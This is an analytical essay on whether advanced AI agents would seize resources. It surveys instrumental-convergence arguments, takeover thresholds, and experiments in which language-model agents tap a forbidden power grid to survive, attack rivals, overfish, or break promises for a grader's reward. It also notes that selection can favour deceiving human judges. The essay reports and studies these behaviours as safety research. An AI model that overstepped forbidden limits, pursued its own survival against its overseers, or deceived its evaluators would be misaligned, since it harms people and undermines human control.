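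Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Humans can restore only so many agents, so as the AI population grows, each agent can expect less help. Human support becomes a scarce resource, and agents that can grow without it have less and less reason to earn it. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour giving humans some help, but not enough for them to survive. However, if AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population also leaves those systems exposed to failures, which limits the harm they can do.

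### Agreements, dominant agents and faithful copying

One agent with a decisive strategic advantage could stop the race by preventing anyone else from expanding. The amount of resources it took would then depend on its own goal, as it does for the lone agents in Bostrom's and Cohen's arguments. Several agents could also stop the race by enforcing limits on one another. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom (2004) likewise argues that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the worst outcomes.

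Such limits have to come early. In the example with a million agents, enforcers would have to find 1,024 copies if they acted in year 10, but more than a million if they waited until year 20. In space, they might never catch up with an offender already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Hendrycks proposes an alliance of cooperating AI agents, with human help, to restrain any that try to seize power. He concedes that it would fail if one agent were stronger than all the others combined, and that the allies might collude against humans.

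For now, people decide which AI systems get computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans choose how much computing power each design receives. People could use this control to reward useful work, but if fooling the human judges also earns a system more computing power, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, so that systems have no human judges to fool.

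Another objection is that AI agents could preserve their goals much more reliably than animals preserve their genes. Computers can store several copies of data and compare them. If each copy of a setting has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about three times in a trillion. An agent that wanted its descendants to share its goal could therefore prevent most accidental changes.

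Faithful copying prevents new differences between agents but preserves existing ones. Selection cannot favour one goal over another if every agent descends from one original and has the same goal. But if the agents descend from a thousand originals with different goals, the goals that lead to the fastest copying can spread without changing. In Harris's model, reproductive success need not rise if AI systems keep redesigning their successors. However, the population ends up concentrated on the most successful design it can reach if success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies.

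Redesign also makes goals harder to preserve, since a successor may have little in common with the system that built it. In a note to AI readers, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asks them not to make themselves evolve, warning that whatever selection doesn't preserve will drift away, so after enough generations a model's descendants would no longer be the same model. This would give agents that care about their goals a reason to avoid evolving, but it wouldn't stop agents that don't care from freely copying and altering themselves.

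### Different values at the same speed

Selection might determine how agents behave while they compete to expand, without determining what they value. Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. The first can also spread as fast as possible, and start creating happy lives only when there is nowhere left to go. The extra instructions its probes would have to carry might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Chance events, such as collisions with meteorites, would make a far larger difference.

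If Shulman is right, the winner could have almost any goal that rewards patience. Selection would still work against agents that want their resources now, care only about their home planet or have a goal that can be fully satisfied, because they have no reason to join the race. The civilisation that values happiness would also use up resources for speed at first, so its good intentions might do little for anyone living in its path. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

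Selection may also have less time to act than Hanson's model assumes. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that his colonists make short hops over many generations. If probes flew directly to distant galaxies, few generations would pass between launch and arrival, so faster variants would have few chances to replace slower ones.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the question again in July 2025, in a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He worries that even if people learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, good values could have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" values focused only on growth and consumption. A commenter guessed that ignoring the locusts entirely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space lacked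 a strong enough advantage.

Shulman's argument also depends on the expansion of the universe, which puts distant galaxies out of reach and ends the race before a tiny handicap can matter. If unclaimed stars went on forever, a handicap of one part in a trillion would be overwhelming after a trillion trillion light-years, and the faster civilisation would surround the slower one and take almost everything beyond. This reverses Cohen's contrast at the frontier, where an endless supply of stars would make agents easier to predict because selection would have time to eliminate all but the fastest.

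## What can be forecast about an agent whose goals are unknown

Selection makes behaviour predictable only over many generations, so an observer needs another basis for forecasting what a single advanced agent would do when its final goal is unknown. The comparison with chess suggests one, since someone who can't predict any of a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win.

An observer can forecast chess results from the two players' ratings alone, without understanding the moves. The Elo system estimates players' strength from their earlier games, and a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points.

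Suppose an observer doesn't know whether a strong program is playing ordinary chess or antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. The program will probably win whichever game it is playing, but the observer can't tell from its strength whether it will have any pieces left. The observer can still predict that it won't let its clock run out, because that loses both games. Researchers who expect agents with different goals to gather resources are in effect looking for something that, like time on the clock, matters whatever the agent is trying to do.

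Two other features of chess may be missing elsewhere. The program needs a winnable position, since even the best program can't checkmate anyone with a lone king. Chess is also zero-sum, so the program's win is the human's loss. Outside chess, an agent can get everything it wants without anyone else losing, unless their goals conflict or they need the same scarce things. If energy were unlimited, an observer could be just as sure that the agent would succeed, but could not tell from that how humans would fare.

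### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for behaviour that most goals lead to. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite list of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The agent knows every state and where each action leads, and it always follows an optimal plan.

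In a simplified version of their main example, a robot stands in a doorway. It can switch itself off for good, or enter room A, which connects to room B. Once inside, it can stay in either room or move between them, but it can't go back to the doorway.

```
doorway → off
doorway → room A ⇄ room B
```

Suppose one of these three places gives a reward of 3 per step, another gives 2 and the third gives 1. The table lists the six possible arrangements and, for each, the best first move for a patient robot, which cares only about where it ends up.

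| Reward when off | Reward in room A | Reward in room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter |

The robot should enter in four of the six cases. With 99 rooms and a different reward in each place, switching off would be best in only 1% of cases.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two actions lead to separate parts of the map, and the options after one include a relabelled copy of the options after the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. The majority can shrink to a tie if the agent is impatient. If the robot values each step's reward at less than half of the previous step's, it should switch off in the fifth case too,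 because the reward in room B comes one step too late.

They also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve its possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now, and V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If each place's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, and 2/3 in room A because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

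An action that leads to more power isn't always best. Suppose a traveller can take one road to a hub that connects to three cities, or another that leads directly to two of them. The hub offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct road is better for two-thirds of reward functions. Turner and colleagues use a counterexample with these values to show that power-seeking is not optimal by definition.

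A real agent's choices also depend on which options it knows about. In another of their examples, one path leads to two endings and the other to three, but two of those three are almost impossible to find. A perfect planner would have more power on the path with three endings, but an agent that hadn't found those two would have more usable power on the other path. An observer who knew all the endings but not which ones the agent had found might therefore predict the wrong path.

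### What the theorem implies about resources

The model in Turner and colleagues' proofs contains no resources and no other agents, so the proofs don't assume scarcity. They assume a finite map, which guarantees that every reward function has a best plan. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

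Extending the robot example shows the effect of scarcity. Suppose a patient robot can reach ten rooms with its own battery, and ten more if it takes a battery that powers someone's home. Counting the off state, it could end up in 21 places, each equally likely to be the best. The robot therefore needs the home's battery in ten cases out of 21. If batteries are unlimited, it never needs the home's battery. Either way, switching off is best in only one case out of 21. So when batteries are unlimited, we can still predict that the robot will avoid being off, but not that it will take the home's battery.

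However, this result treats the home as irrelevant to the robot's goals. If the map has two states for each room, one with the home lit and one with it dark, half of the 40 states have a dark home. With random rewards, the best state is then about as likely to have a dark home as a lit one, even if batteries are unlimited. If the map also distinguished a thousand ways of wrecking the home, nearly every arrangement of rewards would favour a wrecked home. So the forecast can depend on how finely the modeller describes the world.

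Thorstad makes a related objection by imagining that designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour.

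Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. A robot that gets a reward of 3 for being off switches itself off, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it do something else. For Thorstad, the important question is how easily the robot's training could have given it different rewards. Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

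### Power as a set of lotteries

Christian Tarsney takes a more general approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He models an agent that makes a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and cares only about the final outcome. Each plan gives each possible outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has.

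Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a small budget, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With a large budget, it can give any one of them 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Any agent that doesn't value all three outcomes equally does better with the large budget, and may even take risks to get it. For example, an agent that assigns a value of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two should accept up to a 37.5% risk of ending up with a worthless outcome in exchange for the large budget.

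Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of preferences, and the probability that the agent values every outcome equally must be zero. He then asks how likely this random agent is to choose more power over less, under four definitions of "more power".

| What the more powerful option offers | The random agent's choice | Tarsney's term |
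|---|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other option, plus others | More likely to take it than not | Strictly convergent |
| Every lottery in the other option, plus room to improve each one in every direction | Takes it with probability 1 | Absolutely convergent |
| The same as the first row, but only after swapping some outcomes' labels | At least as likely to take it as not | Weakly convergent |
| The same as the second row, but only after swapping some outcomes' labels | More likely to take it than not | Strictly convergent |

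The large budget fits the second row of the table. Tarsney argues that survival usually fits it too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore the information. The case for resources is weaker because of the idealisation mentioned earlier.

Most real choices don't fit any of the four rows, because they open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and makes the other three equally likely. The boost gives one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

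| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Once Cohen's agent controls its reward, it is easy to please in this sense, because it values almost equally all futures in which nothing interrupts that reward. An agent whose only goal is to prove one very difficult theorem is hard to please. An observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't predict whether a random agent will take the veto or the boost. Tarsney uses choices like this one to prove his fifth proposition, that no complete ranking of situations, by power or anything else, can always indicate which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

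### When near-absolute power is within reach

The ranking problem matters less if one option is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than absolute power, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Suppose there are a hundred possible outcomes, all equally likely unless the agent tries to seize control. If it succeeds, it can choose the outcome, but if it fails, it gets the worst one. An agent that finds only one outcome worthwhile should try if its chance of success is above 1%. An agent that would be content with 99 of the outcomes should try only if its chance is above 99%. If the agent's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 50%. At a 30% chance of success, whether an agent should try depends on its goal, but at 99.9%, all three agents should try.

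Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less useful in a world of many powers, where even the strongest can't hope to control everything. Seeking power in such a world is risky and may also mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

Tarsney's proofs assume a finite number of outcomes, so utility has a limit and expected utility is always defined. They don't assume a limited supply of energy. If the agent alone had unlimited resources, it might already have near-absolute power and little reason to seek more, and its behaviour would depend almost entirely on its unknown goal. If everyone had unlimited resources, the world could have many powers. Cohen's phrase "extremely uncertain" fits both cases. Tarsney expects power-seeking to be easiest to predict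 in cases like Cohen's finite one, where an agent can outwit all its opponents.

### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts with random goals but finds much less convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires give each possible world a random value. These values are independent of one another, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount.

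Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, whatever they are. But with three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best. An option with predictable consequences is more likely to be either the best or the worst, because one that could lead to many different worlds tends to have a middling value. In one of Gallow's examples, the most predictable of three options is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

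Gallow also finds biases towards keeping desires unchanged and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards surviving, gathering resources or developing technology. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery. The biases may also be small. A bias towards one of n options means only that its probability is above 1/n, so with a thousand options the probability could be just 0.2%.

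A reader of Gallow's forum draft described an agent that could spend its early steps gaining resources or better technology, and expected it to prefer doing so under most random goals. Gallow replied that there is some bias towards a first step that leads to more plans, but that those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in the reader's example.

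The reader then objected that the result about options A and B compares complete plans, while a forecaster wants to know how an agent will begin. Suppose an agent will make a million small changes to the world, and spending the first step on better technology lets it make each later change ten times larger. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to suit Sia, almost all the best plans could start with better technology. In the same way, a shop that sold 90% of the tickets in a lottery probably sold the winning one, even though every ticket is equally likely to win.

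The definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suits the forecaster's question better. It compares the expected utility of two first actions, assuming the agent follows the same rule after each.

Another reader asked whether the bias towards predictability would lead Sia to get rid of other agents. Gallow thought it might not, because a plan to eliminate humanity would have to adapt to human resistance, which is hard to predict. A future without humans might also offer Sia fewer choices.

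Other readers criticised Gallow's assumption that the value of one world is no guide to the value of another, because an agent would normally value similar worlds similarly. If an agent considers a world with a million paperclips excellent, it should consider a world with a million and one about as good, but under Gallow's assumption it could just as easily consider the second world terrible. Almost none of the resulting agents would just want more of something, as the agents in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples often do. This makes it less surprising that Gallow finds no general demand for resources.

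Even the bias towards keeping desires unchanged is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents don't tend to preserve their goals, because changing a goal isn't a mistake about how to achieve it. But an agent that wants there to be many paperclips next year can foresee that there will be fewer if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to resist the change beforehand.

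Gallow assumes a finite number of possible worlds but makes no assumption about how much energy they contain, so the results apply whether energy is scarce or plentiful. If Gallow is right, scarcity alone doesn't make an agent with random desires likely to take what others have. This objection doesn't apply to Cohen's forecast, because he assumes the agent has a particular goal, maximising reward over a long period.

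### From useful to catastrophic

Real AI systems get their goals from training, not from a random draw. Thorstad argues that theorists have not shown that such systems would pursue power regardless of the consequences, and he separates three claims that those theorists often combine.

| Claim | What it means | Money as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals | Almost anyone could use more money |
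| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Hardly anyone tries to take over the world for money |

An agent could find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that he would not rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

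Turner and colleagues' theorem does not show that an agent with unknown goals would pursue something catastrophic, because an agent could keep its options open in order to help people or save whales. Thorstad adds that resistance to being switched off becomes a catastrophic problem only if the agent is already pursuing something catastrophic, which the argument was supposed to establish.

Showing that training gives AI systems slightly wrong goals is also not enough to show that they are dangerous. An agent that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly dangerous. Thorstad says that a dangerous agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or be able to achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighed its concern for humans.

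Whether an agent disempowers humanity can depend on how many resources there are. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility from each paperclip and loses 10²⁰ units if it disempowers humanity. It would leave humans in control if taking over let it make 10¹⁵ extra paperclips, but it would take over if that let it make 10²⁵. A larger finite supply of resources would therefore make this agent more dangerous. If everyone had unlimited resources, it would gain no paperclips by disempowering humans, though it might still do so if they threatened its goal.

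Researchers have found many cases in which training produced the wrong goal. One agent was supposed to reduce the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The model, which was already far from the best available, refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

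That answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but not how a more capable agent would act under pressure. The late version of o3 in the experiment described earlier could presumably also recognise that breaking a promise was wrong, but it usually broke its promise when it expected the grader to reward that. Breaking a promise is much less serious than disempowering humanity, so the result doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim. But it weakens the case for relying on a model's moral understanding.

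Tarsney considers agents that might dislike the act of seeking power. He argues that if nothing is known about an agent's values, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. The possibility of dislike therefore means that an agent is not certain to seek power, but it may still be more likely than not to do so. Thorstad's objection is stronger when something is known about the agent's training. Tarsney also points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. Thorstad argues only that the case for catastrophe is incomplete, which is no reason to put that chance near zero.

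### The record of forecasts about AI

Whether an agent could get near-absolute power depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts of AI capabilities with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
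| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems |

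The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Forecasters can learn from such errors because they can extrapolate from past test scores and revenue. They have no past data on agents with more energy than they could use, or with a real chance of controlling the world. Nor can they predict how such agents would behave from test scores, since an agent that wants to calculate pi forever and one that wants to help people could both score 94% on FrontierMath.

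The record still matters for Cohen's forecast because he expects agents to cooperate while they are too weak to win and to seize resources once they are strong enough. If capabilities keep arriving earlier than most people expect, researchers will have less time to learn agents' goals before any agent becomes that strong.

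## What experiments with AI agents show about scarcity and plenty

Nobody has data on agents with more energy than they could ever use, but researchers can build small simulated worlds and vary the resources available to the agents in them. DeepMind did this with a game called Gathering, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, and the apples grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

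After 40 million steps of trial and error, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival away for a long time. They fired less when apples were abundant. This makes sense because an agent surrounded by apples loses reward whenever it stops to fire, and it gains little from a rival's absence. The agents learned to attack because it increased their reward, without any exposure to human stories about fighting over food.

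Leibo and colleagues also built a hunting game, Wolfpack, in which both agents earn a reward if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Both games have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change to the set-up could have opposite effects on cooperation in the two games. A result about scarcity in one simulated world may therefore not hold in another.

### A forbidden power grid

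Later experiments use language models, which start out with a lot of information about human conflict and morals. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of one model into a simulation called DECIDE-SIM and told each that its primary goal was to survive for 13 turns. Each copy lost one unit of power per turn and needed 12.5 to last until the end.

An agent can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or receive power from another agent. It can also tap the city's power grid, which supplies 10 units at a time and never runs out. Agents are told in the prompt that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that tapping it harms people, and that they must not do it. Agents must move to the right room before doing any of these things, and moving takes a whole turn.

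The researchers compared three levels of supply. At the lowest, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, exactly enough for all four agents to survive if they share it equally. The agents and the battery start with 15 units each at the middle level and 30 each at the highest. At both of these levels, an agent can survive by doing nothing.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of 11 models ten times at each level, for 330 of the study's 570 runs. The other 240 tested ways of restraining the agents. The table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents together tapped the grid, and how many agents survived at the lowest level.

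| Model | Taps, highest supply | Taps, middle supply | Taps, lowest supply | Survival, lowest supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
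| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

The three models with the most violations clearly committed more when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid nearly 60% more often at the lowest power level than at the highest. But six of the 11 models showed no significant change, and the differences between models were far larger than the differences between levels. Averaged over all 11, violations fell by only about a fifth, from 14.4 per run at the lowest level to 11.2 at the highest, where agents had more than twice the power they needed.

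The agents that tapped most also took far more than they could use. At the highest level, the four copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash started with 120 units between them and needed 50, but collected roughly 277 more. The models' recorded reasoning suggests that they simply misjudged how much they needed, although the behaviour resembles the insatiable appetite in Cohen's forecast. In one run, a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 16 units on the fifth turn, easily enough to reach the end, but described its power as "dangerously low".

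The simulation may have contributed to this mistake by warning any agent with fewer than 5 units that it is in a personal crisis. An agent that starts with 15 units and takes nothing will see the warning in the last few turns, even though it has enough to finish, while one that starts with 30 will never see it. The warning could therefore explain some of the difference between the middle and highest levels.

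At the other extreme, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never drew power from the grid, and more than half of their copies ran out of power at the lowest level. All of them could have survived if each had taken 2.5 units from the battery. Hardly any agent of any model gave power to another. When power was scarce, these agents ran out because they failed to divide a sufficient supply, and no human lost anything.

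No one was harmed in the other runs either, since the hospitals existed only as a sentence in the prompt. A model that taps the grid may be playing a character in a survival story, and its instructions were to put survival first. The experiment shows that some models will break an explicit rule against harming people when a prompt gives them a competing goal, but not that they would adopt that goal on their own.

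### Fighting over the last of the energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents a prompt that described a grid with sources of energy and stated that agents die when their energy runs out. The prompt listed what an agent could do, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing another agent to take its energy, but did not tell agents to try to stay alive.

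In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could at most double the killer's remaining time. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

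Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but their results are mixed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash did. They also conclude that every model showed some kind of survival-oriented behaviour, but they count attacking, sharing and reproducing as examples, so almost anything the agents did would have qualified.

In longer runs with plenty of food and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often but still attacked occasionally. With the same instructions and the same surplus, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they had built up their energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Only the GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved as if they had a goal that could be fully satisfied.

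Attacks don't always increase with scarcity. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) placed 16 language-model agents on a small grid with a fixed number of places to gather resources. The study kept the supply constant and raised the upkeep, the amount each agent had to use per turn to stay alive.

| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 |
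| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 |

Attacks were most frequent at the lowest upkeep, and trade was most frequent at middle levels. At an upkeep of 8 or more, the agents died within 12 turns and spent most of their moves searching for resources. At 15, no agents traded. Attacks may have fallen at higher upkeep partly because agents died sooner, leaving fewer attackers. Resources were scarce even at the lowest upkeep, where at least 12 of the 16 agents died. Each upkeep level was run only once, so the pattern is only a hint that desperate agents may be too busy looking for food to fight.

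Agents cooperated despite limited food in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where they have short lives and can leave written objects for later agents. They developed cooperative norms, divided up work and tried to set up forms of government.

### When thinking uses up the supply

Language-model agents can usually think for as long as they like in a simulation. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking use energy. Five models, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, shared a small economy for 30 rounds. Every token a model generated (a word or part of a word) reduced its energy, according to the formula:

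energy used = 0.015 × tokens × √(billions of parameters)

A model with 4 billion parameters used 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and one with 9 billion used 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and if several answered the same question, they split the reward. An agent with no energy left switched off until another agent donated some.

The researchers expected agents to struggle when they cut the number of questions per round from 12 to 6. Among agents told to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models stayed on for all 30 rounds in every run, with either 12 or 6 questions. The two larger models ran out of energy in every run under both conditions. With 6 questions, one lasted an average of 9 rounds, down from 14, and the other lasted 7, up from 5. With only five runs per condition, differences of this size could easily be due to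 chance.

The larger models did badly because they generated more tokens than their answers earned. Cohen, by contrast, expects the better thinker to win a contest over energy. A far more capable agent would presumably notice that it was thinking too much, but the result shows that intelligence helps in such a contest only if it brings in more than it uses.

In a separate test, agents could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did so, four times, and only when told to maximise its own energy. Sabotaging a question took up the agent's turn, so the agent lost the chance to earn hundreds of units. In Gathering and DECIDE-SIM, by contrast, the harmful action brought in more of the scarce resource. The difference suggests that scarcity leads agents to cause harm mainly when doing so is a good way to get more of the resource.

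Plenty also had a downside. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting extra energy for using larger models, every agent had enough energy and none switched off. Agents whose goal was to maximise the group's energy then stopped donating, since no agent needed help. They also chose the same question as another agent about 20 times per run, up from about 9. The researchers suggest that avoiding such clashes matters less when agents have energy to spare.

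### A lake that can run out

Agents can also create scarcity by using a renewable supply too quickly. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had groups of agents fish in a shared lake. If R fish remain after the day's catch and the lake can hold K, the stock grows before the next round by:

growth = r × R × (1 − R/K)

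The growth rate, r, was 0.2 in the harsh environment and 0.6 in the rich one. A lake that can hold 1,000 fish and has 500 left would gain 50 fish in the harsh environment and 150 in the rich one. If the agents left only 100, the gains would fall to 18 and 54. The agents didn't know the growth formula and had to learn from their catches. They could punish one another, see how well others were doing, and vote on a rule for the group. Each run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

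Some agents began with an altruistic principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. In the harsh environment, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they began with altruistic principles. Groups of smaller models overfished and collapsed early regardless of the principles they began with.

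In the rich environment, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that an agent starved even though the lake was well stocked. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds because it gradually raised its catch, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o kept to cautious limits and lasted about 30. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups survived in this environment, and the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2%.

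How long a group lasted also depended on its society's rules. In tests with some of the models, groups that could neither vote nor learn from one another's results lasted 16 rounds on average, while groups that could only vote lasted 27. Selfish groups, whose agents started with the principle of taking as much as they could, lasted 38 rounds when they could only vote, so a shared limit helped even these agents.

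Gupta and colleagues also ran simpler simulations with rule-following agents in place of language models. When penalties for overfishing were weak, these groups could look stable at first and collapse only after the fish stock had run down. An experiment as short as DECIDE-SIM's 13 turns could miss such a collapse.

### More capable agents and limited capacity

AI agents can cause a shortage without being greedy or hostile. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that each request a reasonable amount of computing power or bandwidth but together request more than the system has, even though they could have shared what was available.

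Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found the opposite. Three or four agents, who knew the limit but could not communicate, repeatedly chose whether to request a unit from a supply of one or two. Groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded the limit in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Three agents sharing one unit would exceed the limit in only 26% of rounds if each requested it at random a third of the time.

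The scoring explains part of this failure. An agent scored a point if it made a request and the total stayed within the limit, or if it held back and the others exceeded the limit. Otherwise it lost a point. The table shows the resulting scores for three agents and one unit.

| Requests | Limit exceeded? | Agents that score a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | No | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 |

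Two requests overload the system but produce as many winners as one request, so agents trying to score points have no reason to prevent the overload. If each agent chose at random, with odds it could not gain by changing, each would make a request half the time. They would exceed the limit in 50% of rounds, or about 57% with four agents and two units. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore roughly what competent self-interested play would produce. The larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

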